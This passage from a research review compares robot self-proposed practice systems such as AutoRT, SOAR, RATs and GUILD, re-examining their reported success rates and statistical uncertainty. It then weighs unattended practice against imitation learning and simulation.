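None of the studies covered here trained the same policy on screened and unscreened versions of one dataset. HazardArena instead added refusals to safe data, and the recovery experiments varied how the robot learned from failure rather than which hazards it had met.

A cleaner test would keep the rooms, movements and number of episodes the same and change only the hazard, for example by replacing a knife with a spoon. It would compare a dataset without hazards, one with the robot's own attempts near them, and one in which teleoperators handle them well. It would also need to score recognition, refusal and recovery separately, because a robot that stops whenever a blade is in view could score perfectly on refusal and still leave a knife hanging over the edge of the counter.

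## How much self-proposed practice improves real robots

Unattended practice takes robot time and carries some risk, so it is worthwhile only if it makes robots better at their tasks. Many studies of self-proposed tasks measure how varied the data is or how long the robot ran, but fewer compare success rates with and without the practice. Of the systems in this table, only AutoRT and SOAR had robots practise in the real world and then tested a retrained policy there.

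| System and test | Who chose the tasks | Practice | Tested on | Baseline | Result | Trials behind each figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRT, picking at new heights | Model | Real, 77,000 episodes | Real robot | 0% | 12.5% | 24 |
| AutoRT, wiping | Model | Same episodes | Real robot | 10% | 30% | 10 |
| SOAR, ten scenes | Model, from lists people wrote | Real, about 120 robot hours | Real robot | 28% | 57% | Probably 10 per task |
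| RATs, full system | Model | Simulated, 50 rounds | Simulation | 23.2% | 43.8% | 600 |
| RATs skills, picking and placing cubes | Model | Simulated, 50 rounds | Real robot | 30% | 38.8% | 80 |
| RATs skills, swapping cubes and closing a drawer | Model | Simulated, 50 rounds | Real robot | 3.3% | 25% | 60 |
| ProactiveVLA | Model, after one given task | Simulated, fixed number of turns | Simulation | 72.1% (practised only the given task) | 76.4% | 800 |
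| IVE, five objects | Model | Simulated | Simulation | 50% (data from people) | 58% | Probably 12 |
| IVE, four objects | Model | Simulated | Simulation | 33% (data from people) | 42% | Probably 12 |
| GUILD, four target tasks | Model, guided by utility estimates | Real demonstrations by people | Real robot | Data split evenly among a model's proposals | About 25% better on average | 20 per task |

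The robots, tasks and starting points all differ, so a bigger gain in one row doesn't mean a better method.

### AutoRT's 34 trials

Ahn and colleagues describe their training experiment as a "sanity check" on AutoRT's data. They used RT-1, an older policy that was quicker and cheaper to train than RT-2. They continued its training on an equal mixture of its original data and AutoRT's, then tested it on two things RT-1 had done badly, picking up objects at unfamiliar heights and wiping.

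After the model was retrained on the new data, successful picks rose from 0 of 24 to 3 of 24, and successful wipes from 1 of 10 to 3 of 10. If the new data had made no difference, a gain at least this large would still occur by chance about 12% of the time for picking and about 29% of the time for wiping. A combined gain this large across the two tasks would occur by chance about 5% of the time.

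The data therefore probably helped, but how much is very uncertain. With 3 successes in 24 attempts, the true success rate could easily be anywhere from 3% to 32%, and with 3 in 10, it could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The team would have needed about 60 wiping attempts with each model to reliably detect a rise from 10% to 30%.

A third model, trained on only the teleoperated part of AutoRT's data, succeeded at 0 of 24 picks and 2 of 10 wipes. Ahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the robots' unassisted attempts were useful. That makes sense for picking, because the scripted routine consisted almost entirely of picks, on surfaces all over four buildings. But the conclusion depends on the same three successful picks. The comparison also has no model given the same amount of extra training on RT-1's original data alone, so the extra training itself may explain part of the gain.

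Even if the result is taken at face value, the policy trained on seven months of collected data still failed seven picks out of eight. Ahn and colleagues call the improvement modest and note that they had aimed for varied data rather than high success rates. They also suggest that the best results would come from developing the policy and the data collection together, as SOAR tried to do.

### SOAR's 120 hours

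SOAR provides stronger evidence that robots can improve through their own practice. Its starting policy was trained on BridgeData V2, a public collection of about 60,000 recordings, and succeeded 28% of the time in SOAR's ten scenes. Fourteen of the 19 objects and three of the five tables were new to the policy. Practice in these scenes produced 416,000 time steps of data, or about 23 hours of movement. Zhou and colleagues then trained a separate policy for each scene on the original data plus the practice data from that scene, and average success rose to 57%.

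The published success rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 10%, which suggests the team ran each task ten times. They tested two to four tasks in each of the ten scenes, so each average probably comes from 200 to 400 trials. With that many trials, a 29-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. Practice also helped in every scene, including the one that produced only 46 episodes marked as successes.

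Some of the gain may have come from how the team prepared the data. The arm had made smaller movements during practice than in the original recordings, so the team summed consecutive commands before training. This probably made the new policy move faster, which could have helped it finish more tasks even if it hadn't learned better movements. Zhou and colleagues don't report testing this change on its own.

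They also compared SOAR's policy, which follows generated goal pictures, with one that takes the instruction directly. These are the average success rates on six tasks:

| Training data | SOAR's policy | Policy trained on instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 33% | 0% |
| With practice data from the same scene | 58% | 32% |
| With practice data from all ten scenes | 65% | 28% |

SOAR's policy finished well ahead of the instruction-trained policy, but most of that lead existed before any practice. With data from the same scene, SOAR's policy gained 25 points and the instruction-trained policy gained 32. With data from all ten scenes, the gains were 32 and 28 points, respectively. Zhou and colleagues conclude that SOAR's policy improved much more effectively, but with ten trials per task, these differences in gain could easily be due to chance.

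SOAR's policy had a clearer advantage in collecting the data. In two hours with an unfamiliar table and objects, the success detector classified 26.1% of its attempts as successful, compared with none for the instruction-trained policy. On a task from the original training data, the rates were 35.0% for SOAR's policy and 13.9% for the instruction-trained one. A system that retrains only on successes needs a policy that already succeeds some of the time, so the instruction-trained policy probably couldn't have improved much by itself in the unfamiliar scene.

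Learning from a robot's own attempts is also hard. Zhou and colleagues trained two earlier methods, RoboFuME and DIAL, on SOAR's practice data. SOAR put a green block in a bowl 80% of the time and took it out 70% of the time, while the other two methods never succeeded at either task. The comparison is somewhat unfair because both methods normally rely on expert demonstrations, and the team gave them none.

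SOAR made existing skills more reliable in new places. Zhou and colleagues leave entirely new skills, and tasks such as pouring and wiping, to future work. They also didn't test whether a few hours of teleoperation in the same ten scenes would have achieved as much as 120 hours of practice. For anyone deciding how to collect robot data, that comparison would be more useful than the one with the starting policy.

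### RATs: play and the agent team

The headline result for RATs reflects both play and a better system for carrying out tasks. The main benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, takes familiar simulated tasks and either moves the objects or changes the instruction. A simple agent that writes robot programs succeeded in 23.2% of 600 trials. Adding both the skills from play and the full agent team, which plans, checks and retries, raised this to 43.8%.

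Zhang and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, both on LIBERO-PRO and on MolmoSpaces, a set of simulated household scenes:

| Benchmark and agent | Without play | With skills from play |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, simple agent | 23.2% | 32.3% |
| LIBERO-PRO, agent team | 36.3% | 44.3% |
| MolmoSpaces, simple agent | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| MolmoSpaces, agent team | 32.8% | 38.0% |

The agent team added 12 to 13 points in every case. Play added eight or nine points on LIBERO-PRO, roughly 40% of the total gain, and about five on MolmoSpaces, roughly 30% of the total. The agent team's LIBERO-PRO figures come from a smaller test with 300 trials, so the last figure differs slightly from the headline result. Either of the five-point gains on MolmoSpaces, taken alone, could be due to chance.

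The skills also helped in a simulator that RATs had never practised in. Across seven tasks in RoboSuite, the simple agent's successes rose from 141 to 172 out of 350. The largest gain was in lifting an object with two arms, from 5 of 50 to 17 of 50, even though the robot had practised with only one arm. Nut assembly failed every time, with or without the skills.

For the real-robot tests, the team gave the simple agent the skills from simulation, with no further practice. It picked up a red cube in 17 of 40 trials with the skills and 14 of 40 without them, and put a cube in a bowl in 14 of 40 with them and 10 of 40 without. The reported gain of 8.8 percentage points combines both tasks. If the skills had no effect, chance would still produce a gain at least this large about one time in six.

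A second real-robot test, which appears only in the appendix, is more convincing. With skills from play in MolmoSpaces, success rose from 0 of 30 to 7 of 30 at swapping two cubes and from 2 of 30 to 8 of 30 at closing a drawer. A combined gain this large would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries. The robot still failed three-quarters of the time, so these skills are far from reliable enough for a home.

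### Two more results from simulation

ProactiveVLA led by only 4.3 points, but against a much stronger baseline, Harness VLA, which used the same planner and number of turns. That lead amounts to 34 more successes in 800 trials, which is close to what chance could explain. ProactiveVLA's worst result, on longer tasks with changed instructions, could also be due to chance.

The difference was much clearer when Tian and colleagues counted each agent's calls to the VLA. ProactiveVLA completed 48% of the tasks with changed goals using at most one call, compared with 19% for Harness VLA. Both agents could also move the arm with other tools, so a task completed with one call may still have taken several movements.

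Exploration seems to have taught the agent to give the VLA better instructions. In 63% of its calls, ProactiveVLA described a specific action, such as gripping the lowest drawer's handle and pulling it straight out. Harness VLA did this in 35% of its calls, and more often gave a general instruction such as "open the bottom drawer of the cabinet".

On longer tasks in simulated kitchens, ProactiveVLA succeeded in 33 of 80 trials and Harness VLA in 24. Six of the nine extra successes came from stirring vegetables and washing lettuce, and the team ran only five trials of each. These results are encouraging, but they don't show which kinds of household task benefit from exploration.

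IVE is the only one of these systems whose developers compared its data with data from people. Lee and colleagues trained policies to rearrange simulated objects to match a goal picture. With five objects, the policy trained on IVE's data succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 50% for the policy trained on human data. With four objects, the rates were 42% and 33%.

The test used six goals, and every success rate is a multiple of one-twelfth, so each figure probably comes from 12 attempts. If so, IVE led by one success in each setting. In a second test, without goal pictures, IVE's data led to more completed tasks than human data when there were five objects (4.1 against 3.6) but fewer when there were four (3.1 against 4.2). IVE's data appears to be about as useful as people's for this narrow kind of task. It was clearly better than data from two novelty-seeking reinforcement-learning methods,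 whose data led to success in at most one attempt in 12.

### What the proposals contribute

Improvement after practice doesn't prove that the model chose good tasks. The robot might have improved just as much by practicing random tasks or following a list that an engineer wrote quickly. The best test is to keep the robot, the policy and the practice time the same and change only how the tasks are chosen.

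SOAR's results can't show how much self-proposed practice helps, because people wrote its tasks and the selection rule often had few options. Ahn and colleagues compared different parts of AutoRT's data, but they didn't train a policy on tasks from a template to test whether the language model's proposals were better.

Hanzhi Chen and colleagues' work on learning from failure offers tentative evidence from real robots. About 400 earlier attempts at tasks proposed by a vision-language model raised the robots' final success rate by 20 percentage points, but a list of simple tasks written by a person might have worked just as well.

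RATs compares proposed tasks with random ones more directly, though only in simulation. On LIBERO-PRO, skills from play with the RATs proposer raised the simple agent's success rate by nine points, while skills from randomly chosen play raised it by 1.5.

GUILD has the best-controlled comparison. Dass and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations and varied how they chose what to record. In simulation, scripts performed the tasks, so demonstration quality didn't depend on the selection method. Random choice did much worse than the other methods. Splitting the demonstrations evenly among a vision-language model's proposals worked about as well as the average plan from eight roboticists, and adding GUILD's utility estimates worked better than either.

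The results on real robots were similar. GUILD averaged higher success than two experts, each with four or five years of experience. The experts' plans worked better on some of the four target tasks than on others. The team ran 20 trials per target task, so a measured success rate of 50% could reflect a true rate from 30% to 70%. The average across tasks is therefore more informative than the result for any one task.

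GUILD also did better than a policy trained on all the recordings in a 49-task collection, even though the collection included data from the target room. This suggests that choosing suitable data can matter more than using more data. Some of the most useful tasks appeared only in later rounds of proposals, which supports asking the model for new proposals as evidence comes in.

A vision-language model's unaided proposals therefore seem about as good as a typical roboticist's plan. This is useful because a model can produce a new plan for every scene at almost no cost. But people and scripts could competently perform whatever tasks GUILD chose, whereas a robot practising alone gains little from even an ideal task if its policy fails every time.

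None of the studies compared here kept a physical robot's practice time fixed and changed only how the tasks were chosen. Such a test would need little robot time beyond the practice itself. Detecting a rise in success from 50% to 60% takes about 390 trials of each policy. At SOAR's 20 seconds per attempt, the 780 trials would take a little over four hours, plus resets.

### When people name the tasks

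Some of the largest gains on real robots come from systems in which people choose the task and the robot practises exactly what it will be tested on. In Hanzhi Chen and colleagues' experiments, average success on seven named tasks doubled after 280 attempts, though the robots had already made 400 attempts at simple tasks. ENPIRE's eight robots became nearly perfect at inserting pins in about 40 minutes. SOAR needed more than 4,000 episodes marked as successes, across ten scenes, to gain 29 points.

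Ghasemipour and colleagues had robots practise pushing blocks and found that adding practice to a policy's initial training used data more efficiently than collecting more demonstrations. SOAR lacks this comparison. The result supports unattended practice in general but not self-proposed tasks, since people had chosen the robots' tasks.

Residual reinforcement learning is another option when the task is known. It leaves the main policy unchanged and trains a small network to correct its movements. The robot starts from behaviour that already works some of the time, so it has less to learn. However, the method needs a dependable reward, which is much easier to provide for one known task than for thousands of new ones.

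The systems with named tasks also required more work from people. Hanzhi Chen and colleagues had people reset the scenes and label the outcomes, and ENPIRE's developers helped build a separate success test for each task. But the robots got accurate feedback and spent little time on anything irrelevant.

Self-proposed practice makes more sense when nobody knows in advance what the robot will have to do. A factory that needs a robot to insert pins should have it practise inserting pins, but a home robot may have to deal with an unfamiliar drawer one day and a new kind of bottle the next. To measure how well self-proposed practice prepares robots for unexpected tasks, researchers have to test them on tasks they haven't practised. Zhang and colleagues did this with RATs, but Zhou and colleagues tested SOAR on the tasks it had practised, so their results provide little evidence of how well it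 would handle unexpected ones.

A robot can also combine the two approaches. In ProactiveVLA, a person supplies the first task and the agent then explores around it. A robot could instead begin with broad practice and switch to a specific task when its owner names one.

### The case for imitation and simulation

One can reasonably argue that self-proposed practice will never be a major source of robot data. The complete SOAR dataset contains about 170 hours of recordings, while The Robot Report gives a figure of half a million hours for Generalist AI's next model, nearly 3,000 times as much. Recordings by people also tend to be better. In AutoRT, teleoperators succeeded about four times as often as the scripted routine, even though their tasks were harder.

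Simulation offers large amounts of practice without wear, resets or danger. RATs learned skills in simulation that helped on a real robot without any real-world practice. If simulators and human recordings keep improving, overnight practice on real robot arms could become an expensive way to collect mediocre data.

A large dataset gives a robot a good start but can't cover every room where it will work. SOAR's starting policy had learned from 60,000 recordings and still failed 72% of the time in new scenes. An average of 12 robot hours of practice per scene then doubled its success rate. The block-pushing experiments with ENPIRE also showed that success in simulation doesn't always carry over to a real robot.

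This reply relies partly on old evidence. BridgeData V2 is small by current standards, and a policy trained on half a million hours of data might start with a success rate of 80% or 90% in an ordinary kitchen. Practice would then have less to add, but it would be more efficient, because more attempts would succeed and a smaller share of the episodes marked as successes would be wrong. Nobody has yet published a test like SOAR's with a policy trained on that much data, so it is hard to predict which effect would matter more.

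For the next few years, robots will probably learn mostly from imitation and simulation, and use real practice to adapt to particular places. Real practice may also improve the simulators by supplying training data for video models such as PlayWorld's. The robot doesn't have to be able to complete the tasks proposed for this purpose, as long as its attempts are safe and add something new to the training data.
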